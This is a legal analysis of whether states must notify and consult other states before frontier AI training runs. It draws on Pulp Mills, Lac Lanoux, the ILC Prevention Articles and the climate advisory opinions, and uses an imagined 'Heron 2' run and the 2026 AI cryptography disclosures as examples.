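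A state can owe a duty to every other state without having to notify all of them. Owing the duty to every state mainly affects who may complain about a breach. The Court thought notification particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, or when other states need the information to cooperate, but it did not say that governments must notify every state about each new power station.

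Under Article 6 of the Institute of International Law's resolution, a state must take steps to notify "all other States" if an assessment indicates a risk of harm to the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction. The same applies if the state learns of the risk in some other way, or if the activity has already begun.

Article 6 covers areas that no government is responsible for, such as the high seas. All states receive the notice because there is no particular neighbour to warn. This reasoning is difficult to apply to an AI attack, because the victims would usually have a government of their own.

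The resolution's two rapporteurs, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), deliberately excluded harm to people and property inside states from *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, even when that harm arrives through the commons. If emissions warm the planet and a country loses land to the rising sea, they treat the loss as ordinary transboundary harm. By the same reasoning, deaths from an engineered disease would come under the ordinary rule, and the state of origin would still have to work out which countries were at risk.

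One way around this would be to treat the internet as a commons. Brunnée and Schrijver mention in a footnote that some scholars count the internet and software code among shared resources. But their project concerned natural systems, and the final resolution defines the environment in terms of things like water, air, soil, plants and animals. They also observe that states have consistently resisted treating resources on their territory as legally common. Most of the internet's equipment is on some state's territory. Even for the high seas, they found little concrete state practice on preventing harm under general international law.

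The Institute's method of giving notice is more useful for AI than its rule. Article 6 allows states to give notice through international organisations, and the International Law Commission suggested the same channel for exchanging information when many states are affected. A government would not have to contact nearly two hundred states separately, so the practical objection to notifying every state is weak.

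### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Lawyers have faced a similar problem with solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. In one version, aircraft would constantly spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. A single country could start this alone. The side effects could include altered rainfall and a disrupted monsoon, and some regions could suffer much more than others.

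Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the customary duty to prevent harm already restricts geoengineering. She thinks a group of states could exempt it from this duty by treaty only if every potentially affected state consented, because a treaty cannot impose burdens on states that have not agreed to it. She considers such consent very unlikely. In February 2024, African governments refused even to discuss a Swiss proposal for more research on geoengineering.

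Her broad account of who is affected includes countries that could never deploy the technology themselves, and perhaps a cold country that had benefited from a warmer climate and objected to the cooling. She draws on Judge Christopher Weeramantry's opinion in the 1996 nuclear weapons case, which called it "unrealistic" to count only states with the technology as specially affected. Weeramantry was discussing whose practice matters most when custom forms, which is a separate question from notification. His point still applies to AI, since a country with no AI industry can be the victim of an AI-assisted attack.

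If a state must consent before others can remove its legal protection, it has a strong claim to at least be notified of the activity, because notice is a far weaker requirement than consent.

The International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere avoid the need to list the potentially affected states. As Sulyok reports, they call for large-scale modification of the atmosphere to take place "in a fully disclosed, transparent manner", with an impact assessment. Public disclosure reaches every potentially affected state, including any that nobody had identified. But the guidelines are not binding, and Sulyok points out that it is hard to say what transparency requires of a specific project.

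The case for notifying every state is stronger for geoengineering than for AI. If geoengineering worked, it would change the climate everywhere, and scientists could use climate models to estimate the effects on each region. Training a model changes nothing abroad unless someone misuses, steals or loses control of the model. A training run is in some ways closer to geoengineering research than to deployment, and Sulyok leaves open whether states owe the same care for both. The African governments' reaction suggests that states at risk may want a say at the research stage, before anyone has built something that is hard to give up.

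### How a state left off the list can ask to be included

Any list of potentially affected states will contain mistakes. Article 11 of the Prevention Articles gives an omitted state a way to correct them:

1. The omitted state asks for notification and sends a documented explanation of why it believes the activity may put it at risk of significant harm.
2. The state of origin takes what the International Law Commission calls a "second look" at its assessment. It then either gives the notice or explains, with documents and within a reasonable time, why it owes none.
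3. If the answer does not satisfy the omitted state, it can require prompt consultations.
4. During the consultations, it can ask for feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period.

Because a request can lead to a suspension, the Commission wanted the requesting state to have reasonable grounds, not just a vague fear. A newspaper article about AI catastrophe would not be enough on its own. A state can make a request without accusing the state of origin of wrongdoing, since the state of origin may have concluded in good faith that there was no risk.

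In the imaginary Heron 2 run, for example, one of the six countries that supplied no data on their hospitals could send an inventory of its hospitals' software, a record of recent attacks and the published test results for Heron 1. Together these would probably be reasonable grounds. A country that feared loss of control would have more difficulty showing such grounds, because little of the evidence would be specific to its territory. It could join other states in a request, since the Commission accepted that several states might share the same belief.

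The 2015 test does not include the Article 11 procedure, so a state of origin might think it is free to decline a request. A state also cannot ask about a training run it does not know about, and it may not learn of the run until the developer releases the model. The procedure would therefore be of little use for AI unless all states received some basic notice first.

### A tiered scheme

The most workable answer is to give all states a little information and the most exposed states much more. The Corfu Channel judgment is a simple precedent, since Albania owed both a general notice to shipping and a direct warning to the ships in most danger. For a frontier training run that carries a risk of significant harm abroad, the scheme could look like this:

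| Kind of notice | Which states receive it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | All states | A proposal, modelled on Article 6 of the Institute of International Law's resolution |
| Direct notice and consultation | States for which the assessment finds a particular risk of significant harm | The 2015 test, applied to AI by analogy |
| Early contact | Directly notified states that need extra time or help to protect themselves | A proposal, based on due diligence |

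For Heron 2, the other 192 members of the United Nations would receive the general notice, probably through an international organisation. The state of origin would also directly notify the 40 countries with outdated hospital software. If five of them could not update their systems before the planned release, officials would contact those five first. Any other state could request direct notice under Article 11.

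The scheme's main weakness is that the state of origin decides who gets direct notice. It might leave out a rival for political reasons, or a poor country because consultation would take time. Article 11 helps only if the omitted state has the experts to write a convincing request. The state of origin should at least record why it notified some states and not others, so a court could later review the decision.

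Poor data would also distort the results. A country that has never surveyed its hospitals' computers may look safe because nobody has found their weaknesses. The assessor should treat missing data as a reason to include a country, although this would make the list longer.

General notices could become so frequent that small foreign ministries would stop reading them. Limiting notices to runs with an assessed risk would reduce their number, but the state of origin would again decide which runs qualify.

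The scheme works least well for the most serious risks. It can separate countries with old hospital software from those with new software, but an engineered epidemic or an AI system outside human control could put every country in the group owed direct notice. The state of origin could not hold 192 separate consultations before a training run. Governments would have to consult through an organisation representing many of them, and they have not yet given any organisation that role.

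## What must other states be told, and when?

Under the International Court of Justice's 2015 test, a state must give notice once its assessment confirms a risk of significant harm. The court did not say what the notice must contain or how long the other state has to reply. The best guidance comes from Pulp Mills and the ILC Prevention Articles, which apply to AI training only by analogy.

### What notice is for

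In paragraphs 113 to 115 of Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice explained that notice lets the other state assess a plan "on the basis of the fullest possible information" and, if necessary, negotiate changes to avoid the damage. If Argentina objected, the river treaty required it to identify the part of the project that worried it, give technical reasons and suggest changes, which no government could do from an announcement without details.

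Notice of a training run is more useful to other states if it describes what the model is likely to be able to do. A health ministry can do little with the news that a developer abroad is planning a powerful model. If it learns that the model will probably be better at breaking into outdated hospital software, it can check its own hospitals and ask the developer to leave hacking out of the training tasks.

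### Before the decision

Under paragraph 120, the state of origin must give notice before it decides whether the project is environmentally acceptable. According to McIntyre, however, Uruguay authorised the ENCE mill more than four months before the joint river commission received the whole file. Argentina passed the file on to the commission, 19 months after the company first submitted its plans to Uruguay.

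Where developers need no permit to train a model, no official decision sets the deadline for notifying other states. The nearest equivalent is the start of pre-training. A notice at release would help them prepare but would come too late to influence the training.

Article 8 of the Prevention Articles requires the state of origin to give timely notice of any risk the assessment indicates, along with the assessment and the available technical information behind it. The state of origin must wait up to six months for a reply before it decides whether to authorise the activity. The International Law Commission thought this would generally give the notified state enough time to evaluate the data and reach its own conclusion. Six months is a maximum, so a shorter period could be reasonable for a run that modestly extends a familiar model.

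Developers would object that six months is longer than many training runs, and that a competitor elsewhere could release a similar model in the meantime. Some of the wait can overlap with planning, because developers reserve chips and electricity in advance. But the earlier the notice goes out, the less anyone knows about what the model will be able to do.

The Commission's commentary partly solves this problem by reading "available" information to include the state's own analysis as well as raw data, and data that arrives after the first notice. A government could therefore send its forecasts before pre-training and the test results at each later checkpoint. Under Article 12, information continues to flow in both directions while the activity is under way, so a notified state that found criminals using the model should tell the state of origin.

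Article 17 sets a separate rule for emergencies, which requires the state of origin to notify the states at risk as soon as it learns of one, by the fastest means it has. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would be a good example. The notification could follow the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which calls for the time and place, the known or assumed cause, the likely development and the protective measures under way. A government can send this information only if the developer has reported it, so it would need a law requiring developers to report emergencies quickly.

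### Why a system card is not notice

In paragraph 110 of Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice held that information from the companies involved or other non-governmental sources could not replace notice from the state. It compared an earlier case in which France owed Djibouti reasons for refusing legal assistance, and reasons that reached Djibouti through the press would not have counted.

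By the same reasoning, a government cannot rely on a developer's system card, which usually comes too late and contains little about harm in particular countries.

A formal notice is more than a formality, even though anyone can read a system card. In the notice, the state of origin tells another government that it considers that country at risk, sets a date for a reply, and identifies the officials who have to answer questions. A small foreign ministry might otherwise never come across the system card. The card for the previous model would be a useful attachment to the notice.

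The Commission lets states choose how to give notice and assumes that they will normally use diplomatic channels, but two states can agree on a different route. McIntyre points out that the judges in Pulp Mills accepted that Argentina and Uruguay could depart from the treaty procedure for a particular project if both consented. Two governments could similarly agree to send AI notices directly between their cybersecurity agencies, whose staff would understand them sooner than embassy staff would.

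The United Nations is an obvious channel for notifying every state. Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, describe a note that China sent to the UN Secretary-General in December 2021, reporting that its space station had twice had to avoid colliding with Starlink satellites. The note came after the danger had passed, but a government could use the same channel for a warning.

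### What a state may keep secret

Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible under the circumstances. For example, according to the International Law Commission's commentary, it can still give a general description of the risk and state the type and extent of the harm that another state may face.

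The wording of this exception is broad, although the Commission describes it as narrow. Almost everything about a training run "concerns" someone's intellectual property, and domestic law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret. The main limit on what a state can withhold is therefore its duty of good faith. A government that withheld nearly everything, including the kind of harm it expected, would breach that duty.

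The model's architecture, or internal design, is the clearest industrial secret, because competitors could copy it and a foreign health ministry would have no use for it. The same usually applies to training methods. If a new method causes the risk, the notice can describe it in general terms, such as "much more practice with software tools".

Training data is sensitive because a developer may have paid for it or spent years collecting it, and because a list of the hazardous biology it contains could help someone assemble the same collection. The notifying state can still disclose whether the data includes such material and whether the developer has filtered it.

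Dangerous test results need the most care. A model's overall score on a hacking test helps other governments judge the danger and gives an attacker very little. But criminals could immediately use the instructions that produced a successful attack, or the name of a program with an unrepaired flaw. The developer should send those details to whoever can repair the flaw, and the government can tell other states what kind of system is at risk.

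Article 14 does not fit this kind of secret very well. Its exception protects the security of the state of origin, but a flaw in hospital software endangers every country that uses the software. The state of origin could usually still rely on the exception, because its own hospitals are likely to run the same software.

The remaining facts are easier to share, because a state can disclose the run's purpose, dates, approximate compute and main safeguards without revealing how to build the model.

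### A draft notice

The Espoo Convention requires a notice to describe the activity and any known cross-border effects, identify the kind of decision that the state of origin may take, and set a reasonable time for the reply. The table applies these requirements to Heron 2, the imaginary training run, with invented dates.

| Item | What the notice would contain | What the state could withhold |
|---|---|---|
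| Purpose | A general-purpose model for internal use and later sale. The developer will not publish the weights. | Business plans |
| Scale | Between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, about ten times the compute of Heron 1 | Exact compute, number of weights, architecture |
| Dates | Notice on 1 March, replies by 1 September. The government then decides whether the run may go ahead. Pre-training would start in October and release would follow in June at the earliest. | Exact location of the computers |
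| Predicted capabilities | A score of 32% to 68% on a set of hacking tests, compared with 30% for Heron 1 | Test questions and successful attack methods |
| Possible harm | More successful attacks on hospitals with outdated software, costing about $60 million a year without further safeguards | Names of vulnerable programs, data on individual countries |
| Proposed safeguards | No hacking among the practice tasks, identity checks on customers who want security help, and a halt if the test score passes 60% | Details that would help someone evade the checks |
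| Contact point | A government office that answers at any hour and can reach the developer's security team | Names of technical staff |
| Attachments | The impact assessment, with a mark and a reason wherever something is missing, and Heron 1's system card | Passages covered by Article 14 |

The receiving state could use this notice to supply missing data on its hospitals, or ask for a later release to allow more time to update them. It could not check the withheld passages, so the independent auditor should confirm in writing that they do not change the conclusions.

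A recipient that thinks the notice lacks detail should say so quickly. Under the river treaty, Argentina's 180 days began only when it had the full documentation, and it had 30 days to report anything missing. Article 8 has no such rule, so the state of origin could argue that the six months had run out while the recipient was still waiting for data.

The notice should also indicate which parts may become public. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 13, the notified state should inform the people at risk before it replies. Hospital managers need to know that attacks may increase, but the data on the weakest hospitals should stay confidential.

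### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

In late 2026 the United States had to decide how much to tell other countries about a danger that AI models had uncovered. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

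The private discussions began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another US government body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA asked them to pause this work. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November, and OpenAI has paused too, according to a Reuters report summarised in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The US government learned of a risk early and asked for changes, as Argentina should have been able to do in Pulp Mills.

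Foreign governments had less opportunity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, its chief technology officer told journalists on 3 December (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A day earlier, three US bodies had issued a public warning without naming any company or discovery (Robinson (2026), in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). The European Commission then said it shared the American concerns, and German officials did not rule out shortening their deadlines for replacing older encryption (Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*). It is unclear whether Washington had told either of them privately.

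The United States probably broke no established rule. Training created models that could find the weaknesses, but the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and existed long before the models. The Prevention Articles also cover only physical consequences. Dasgupta and Gupta argue for a wider duty, under which any state that knows of an impending disaster would have to notify the states at risk, even if the danger does not come from its territory. That duty would have applied to Britain as well once it knew. But they describe it as an emerging norm, and "impending disaster" may be too strong here, since the American and British authorities saw no immediate threat to the public.

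A duty to notify would mainly have given other governments more time. They did not need to know which algorithms were weak or how the models had found the weaknesses, because the remedy was to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say their findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Switching takes years, so a few months' warning would have made a limited difference overall, but it would have mattered for the most sensitive systems, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption fails.

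Full disclosure would have been dangerous. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Some recipients would have had a reason to exploit the weaknesses instead of repairing them. But Chinese banks and hospitals also depend on encryption, so China could be both a potentially affected state and one the United States did not want to help.

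Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Because the post was also a public sign of what the company's models could do, a notice for a similar training run after July should have listed the discovery of cryptographic weaknesses among the predicted capabilities.

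Article 14 suggests a reasonable compromise for the later findings. The United States could have told other governments in confidence that AI had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, that the new standards were unaffected, and that governments should switch to them sooner. This is close to what the public learned in December. Even this would have carried some risk, because a rival that learned such weaknesses existed might have searched harder for them.

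Saying little in public also caused problems. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research on the newer encryption, and Martin reports that the warning did not make clear whether the two were connected. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. An earlier confidential notice would have let other governments prepare accurate advice before the story became public.

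According to Faisal, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant findings from AI code-breaking. This would ensure that the US government had findings to pass on. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may prefer that other countries keep using weak ones. A separate body responsible for defending computer systems should therefore have a say in when to notify those countries.

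## What does consultation require if no state has a veto?

A state that receives notice of a training run may ask for the run to be changed, delayed or cancelled. The state of origin must then consult it in good faith but does not need its agreement. The leading authority is an arbitration between France and Spain over a lake in the Pyrenees.

### A quarter of a river

Lake Lanoux is in France, but its water flows into the River Carol, which crosses into Spain after about 25 km. France wanted to send the lake's water down the other side of the mountains to the River Ariège and generate electricity on the way. This would take a quarter of the Carol's flow, and 18,000 farmers in Spain used the river's water, according to a note in an edited version of the Arbitral Tribunal's award, *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957).

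The Arbitral Tribunal's award in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) traces the talks over France's plan to divert the lake's water back to 1917, when Spain first asked France not to go ahead without its agreement. At first France offered compensation but no water. In 1953 it offered to return part of the water, and in 1954 all of it, through a tunnel from the Ariège that would join the Carol before the border.

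France improved the offer again in late 1955. A joint commission would supervise the works, an official from Spain's consulate in Toulouse could enter any installation, and Spain would get at least 20 million cubic metres of water a year. In March 1956 France also offered to return more of the water in the irrigation season and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain refused to consider these offers because it objected to any diversion, and proposed a scheme that left the water in its natural course. France resumed work on 3 April 1956, and that November the two governments agreed to go to arbitration.

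Spain argued that France needed Spanish agreement under both an 1866 boundary treaty and customary law. It cited many other river treaties and more than thirty legal writers. It also objected that the scheme would put a natural flow under French control, allowing France to cut off the water.

### The tribunal's answer

The tribunal rejected Spain's main claim, that France needed its agreement, because this would have let Spain veto a project on French territory, even for arbitrary reasons. The tribunal would accept such a restriction on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence, and it found none in the treaty or in custom. States drafting a 1923 convention on hydroelectric power had considered requiring agreements between neighbours but had dropped the idea.

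The Arbitral Tribunal's answer to Spain's fear of French control is especially relevant to AI. The tribunal observed that technology had given people tools they could use to break their promises as well as to serve the common good, but that states had not made possession of these tools depend on permission from the countries they might threaten. It knew of no rule that stopped a state from putting itself in a position to seriously injure a neighbour, and it would not presume bad faith.

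A government could quote this passage to a neighbour that feared how the government might use a powerful model. The passage would help less if the neighbour feared accidents, criminals or loss of control, because the tribunal was discussing deliberate misuse by the state itself. The tribunal also noted that Spain had not clearly alleged an abnormal risk from the works, whereas a state worried about a dangerous training run would allege such a risk.

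France still had to consider all the Spanish interests at stake, including those that were not legal rights, and satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed. It had to examine Spain's counter-proposals, though it could prefer its own plan. If the talks failed because Spain was stubborn, France's final plan still had to give Spanish interests a reasonable place. The tribunal compared France's offers over the years, found that France's position had changed a great deal, and decided that it had met these duties.

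The award is a limited precedent for dangerous activities because the tribunal accepted that Spain would receive as much water as before, and so did not have to decide whether a state may proceed when serious harm is likely. Article 9 of the ILC Prevention Articles covers activities that risk significant harm, and it does not give the affected state a veto either. But it preserves that state's other rights, so a government that has consulted properly must still take due care to prevent the harm.

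### What counts as bad faith

The tribunal gave several examples of conduct that would break the duty to negotiate in good faith:

- breaking off the discussions without justification;
- delaying them abnormally;
- disregarding procedures that both sides had agreed;
- systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 9 adds a test from a 1969 judgment of the International Court of Justice, under which talks are not meaningful if either side insists on its position "without contemplating any modification of it". This seems stricter than the Lac Lanoux award, since France never gave up the diversion. The two are compatible if a state may insist on going ahead but must be flexible about how it does so. A government could therefore insist on holding a training run, provided it was willing to change the tests,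 the safeguards or the dates. If it sent every country the same reply and changed nothing, it would probably be in breach.

Affected states can act in bad faith too. A country with its own AI developers might prolong the talks to delay a competitor, or ask for technical details it wanted to copy. The Commission let the state of origin go ahead if talks failed, partly because an affected state might otherwise paralyse them.

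### Can training start while the talks are under way?

The Lac Lanoux tribunal held that a state does not have to suspend an activity because of a dispute unless it has promised to. It thought such promises were normal, since talks go better if neither side fully exercises its rights during them. France had made one in 1949, when it agreed to leave the lake as it was while a joint group of engineers studied the question. The group achieved nothing, and the tribunal held that France's promise ended when the group did, even though France had set no end date.

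In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice took a stricter line, holding in paragraphs 143 to 157 that Uruguay could neither authorise nor build the mills while consultation and negotiation were under way, because doing so would have made the talks pointless. The talks had failed by 3 February 2006. Argentina wanted construction to stop until the judgment, but the Court held that Uruguay could build "at its own risk" after that date. The treaty let the Court decide whether Uruguay had broken the rules, but not whether the mills should go ahead.

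This standstill came from the 1975 river treaty, which set two periods of 180 days. It is less clear whether custom contains a standstill. In paragraph 145 the Court called the treaty "perfectly in keeping" with international law, because good faith governs cooperation between states. The Court reasoned that talks become pointless if work has already begun, and that reasoning would apply to any consultation. Uruguay had even accepted that international law generally forbids a state to carry out a project during negotiations.

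On the other side, the International Court of Justice (2015) required good-faith consultation under custom but mentioned no waiting period. The Prevention Articles contain only a partial standstill. Article 8 bars authorisation only while the state awaits a reply, for up to six months. Article 9 requires the states to agree on a reasonable time frame when consultations begin, but it does not forbid authorisation during the talks. Suspension under Article 11 is available only to a state that received no notice.

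Donoghue warned against inferring detailed customary rules from these articles, or from a judgment that interprets a particular treaty, such as Pulp Mills. The safest conclusion is that custom contains no fixed 180-day standstill, but that a state acts in bad faith if it does something during the talks that makes them pointless.

The other state's request determines which steps would make the talks pointless. If that state wants hazardous biology left out of the training data, starting pre-training with that data would largely defeat the request. If it is worried only about who will have access to the model, training could begin during the talks, but release could not.

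Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case for a standstill during consultation, because a court could not reverse the release once thousands of people had downloaded them. In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice found in 2006 that building the mills did not create a fait accompli, since it could still rule on them later, although its final judgment did not order Uruguay to dismantle the Botnia mill.

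### A timetable for a training run

The river treaty's periods are long by the standards of AI development. The length of a training run can be estimated from its compute and the number of chips:

length of run = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second on each chip)

Training Heron 2, the imaginary model, takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer uses 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. DeepSeek reported that pre-training its V3 model in 2024 took less than two months on about 2,000 chips.

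New versions of the leading models can also come only about two months apart. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 in November. Such an update may not involve new pre-training, so completely new models probably appear less often. But a competitor that kept up this pace could release three new versions during a 180-day standstill and six during a 360-day one.

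With Heron 2's notice on 1 March, the first 180 days would end on 28 August, before the planned start on 1 October, and so would cause no delay. The second 180 days would end on 24 February, which would delay the start by almost five months and move the earliest release from June to late October.

The following proposed timetable would keep the October start. It uses the six-month limit in Article 8 and continues consultation during training.

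| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The state of origin sends the notice and the assessment. |
| 1 April | Other states report any missing information. |
| 1 June | Talks begin with the states that have already replied. |
| 1 September | The period for replies ends, and late repliers join the talks. |
| 21 September | The state of origin decides and sends its reasons to every state that replied. |
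| 1 October | Pre-training begins. |
| Early January | The other states receive the first test results and have two weeks to comment before post-training. |
| April | They receive the results of tests with software tools, before wide internal use. |
| May | The states hold final talks on the release date and on who will have access. |
| June | The developer may release the model. |

The main drawback is that a state replying on the last day gets only three weeks of talks before the decision. The later rounds partly make up for this, but by January the developer has spent most of its computing budget and will resist large changes. A promise not to begin before 1 October should state that date, since the Lac Lanoux case shows how easily two governments can disagree about when an open-ended promise ends.

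### What a state could ask for short of a halt

In consultations on Heron 2, the state of origin would want a firm end date, protection for the developer's secrets, and some assurance that rivals were not using the talks to catch up. Other states would want time to prepare and safeguards they could check. France's offers to Spain are a useful model because France made them without giving up its project.

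| Request | What France offered Spain | What a state could ask for with Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | No direct counterpart | Hacking tests on the software its own hospitals use |
| Stronger safeguards | A guaranteed minimum of water each year | A binding promise to stop if the hacking score passes 60% |
| Access to results | Entry to the installations for a consular official | A visit by its experts to see full test results at each checkpoint |
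| Joint supervision | A commission with equal numbers from both countries | A panel to check that the safeguards are switched on |
| Delayed release | Water returned when farmers needed it | A release date that gives hospitals time to update |

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. With the safeguards proposed in the notice, Heron 2 would add about $20 million of harm a year, so a three-month delay by itself would avoid only about $5 million. If half of the exposed hospitals used those months to update their software, the harm would also fall to roughly $10 million in every later year. A state that asks for more time should therefore explain how its hospitals would use it.

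States can also ask for a pause on one line of work. Anthropic, for example, paused cryptography research at the NSA's request but still released new models in November 2026. That request came from the company's own government, which had far more influence over it than a foreign ministry would have.

Article 10 of the Prevention Articles lists factors for judging an affected state's requests, including the degree of risk, the importance of the activity and the cost of prevention. One factor is whether the affected state will help to pay, so a rich country that wanted extra tests might offer to fund them. Another is the standard the affected state applies to similar activities at home. A government that lets its own developers train without outside testing would be in a weak position to demand such testing from other states.

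### Does consultation matter in a race?

There is a good argument that consultation without a veto is empty when states are racing to build the most capable models. A government that believes a rival is two months behind will see any long delay as a strategic loss. It can hold the meetings, reject every burdensome request, give plausible reasons and go ahead. The other state would then have to prove bad faith, probably after the model's release and without having seen the relevant documents.

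France also had more reason for restraint than a leading AI power would. The Arbitral Tribunal noted that if France cut off the Carol, it would harm its own farmers and expose itself to "formidable reprisals" along the whole border. A small country with no AI industry has little to threaten a leading AI power with.

But Lac Lanoux is also good evidence for the opposite view. During the talks, France went from offering compensation to returning all the water, although it always denied that Spain had a veto. Spain also got a binding agreement after losing the case. The *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* required the French electricity company to return as much water as it diverted. The joint supervisory commission was still meeting in 1965, according to the *Exchange of letters constituting an agreement between France and Spain* (1970).

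Consultation also forces a government to put its reasons and some of its information on record. The Lac Lanoux tribunal could judge France's good faith because it had decades of letters and minutes showing what each side had offered. With a similar record for a training run, a court could tell whether a safeguard was too expensive or nobody had looked into it. Officials who know they must answer a foreign expert's questions in writing have a reason to ask the developer those questions first.

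The case for consultation is stronger when the changes sought would delay the developer only slightly, such as removing hacking tasks from training or warning hospitals before release. It is much weaker when only a long pause or cancellation would reduce the danger, as with a serious risk of losing control of the model, because a state racing to develop AI is unlikely to agree to either and customary law does not let another state insist.

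### Consulting nearly two hundred states

If a training run puts every country at risk, a veto would be almost impossible to operate. Suppose each of the other 192 members of the United Nations had only a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest:

chance of at least one refusal = 1 − 0.99¹⁹² ≈ 85%

Without vetoes, the difficulty is hearing so many governments in a few months. Article 9 entitles any of the states concerned to request consultations, so the state of origin would need a way to combine them. One option is in Article 6 of the Institute of International Law's 2025 environmental resolution, which allows states to consult through competent international organisations. It also requires them to consult about precautions if the harm could be serious or irreversible. The resolution gives no detailed procedure, so a government would have to design one for AI.

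For Heron 2, the organisation could invite written comments from every state and group those that raise the same question. The state of origin would then answer each question once, in a reply shared with all states. The 40 countries with outdated hospital software could choose a few delegates to negotiate for them, supported by experts they all trusted. A country with an unusual problem, such as a single hospital serving the whole population, could still ask for its own talks.

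Each country would have to agree to be represented this way, since neither the organisation nor the state of origin could take away its right to be consulted. Some countries would worry that the delegates might accept a safeguard that protected large hospitals but not small ones. The delegates should therefore report back before accepting anything, which would take up part of the summer.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect with so many participants. The state of origin could send all states the summary and the reasons for its decision, but show the detailed test results only to the delegates' experts, at a secure site. Rival governments would still learn something about the model. The state of origin would have to accept some of that risk, because it could hardly claim to have consulted countries in good faith if it had told them too little to form a view.

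## How should an assessment treat risk that many developers create together?

In the river cases, the Court examined one project at a time. Frontier developers train models in several countries at once, so a government could find that the risk from each run on its territory is tolerable even though the combined risk of all the runs is not. Cumulative impact is the legal term for the combined effect of many activities, each of which may be insignificant alone. The most recent authorities on assessing cumulative impact are the two advisory opinions on climate change, which results from many sources of emissions together.

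### What the climate opinions require

ITLOS (2024) interpreted Article 206 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers planned activities that may seriously harm the marine environment. In paragraph 365, it said that the article's broad wording "does not preclude" an assessment from covering the cumulative impacts of the planned activity and others. This permits a state to assess cumulative impacts but does not require it to. In paragraph 367, however, it concluded that a state must assess any planned activity that may cause substantial pollution or significant harmful changes through its emissions, "including cumulative effects".

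These statements are compatible because paragraph 367 concerns when an assessment is required, while paragraph 365 concerns its content, which the tribunal left to each state's legislation. But if a state must make an assessment because of cumulative effects, an assessment that ignored them would be pointless.

The International Court of Justice went further in 2025, in a statement about customary law. It said in paragraph 276 that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined acts of several states and of private actors under their jurisdiction, even if any one state's share is difficult to identify. States "must assess the possible cumulative effects" of their own acts and of planned activities under their jurisdiction or control. To support this duty, the Court quoted paragraph 365 of the ITLOS opinion, although that passage concerns what an assessment may cover. It cited no state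 practice at that point.

The Court was more flexible about method. In paragraph 297 it described the environmental impact assessment as one expression of a more general rule that states must assess environmental risks. It added in paragraph 298 that states may reasonably assess greenhouse gas emissions through "general procedures" covering different kinds of activity, but it still considered separate impact assessments important for "particularly significant" individual projects.

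### Why a small source still counts

The Court found in paragraphs 277 and 279 that an activity can give rise to the duty of prevention even if it is insignificant in isolation, because the risk to the climate comes from the sum of all emitting activities. The fact that one power station produces a tiny fraction of the world's emissions therefore does not by itself rule out the duty.

The duty can also bind a whole country whose own emissions would pose no significant risk by themselves, as Bankes explains in *What Are the Implications of the International Court's Climate Change Advisory Opinion*. Brunnée thinks the "drop in the ocean" argument no longer works, and cites the European Court of Human Rights, which held in a case against Switzerland that a state cannot evade its responsibility by pointing to other states. If every government could leave out its small sources, nobody would assess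 a large part of the harm.

The state has to assess the combined effect of many small sources, but under paragraph 298 it can cover them in one general procedure instead of studying each one separately. A start-up that trains modest models would therefore probably not have to write an impact assessment, even if these duties extend to AI. Its government would still need to know roughly how many such companies there were and what their models could do together.

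### How lawyers read the ICJ opinion

In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer (2026) finds it unclear what the duty of prevention requires and how a court could test whether a state has complied. His criticism covers the whole duty, not only the part about assessment. He thinks the Court hinted at a solution in which judges would look at a set of signs that a state is making a proper effort, such as a long-term strategy, consistent policies and a requirement to assess projects. Repeated failures would create a rebuttable presumption that the state lacked due diligence.

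On this reading, a missing impact assessment is one bad sign among several, and Mayer reads the Court as only suggesting, in paragraphs 297 and 298, that states may have to require such assessments. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, reads the Court as treating impact assessment both as part of due diligence and as a separate general requirement. Her reading is closer to the wording of paragraph 297, which refers to a "rule". Mayer's is closer to the end of paragraph 298, where the Court called project assessments important but did not say states must carry them out.

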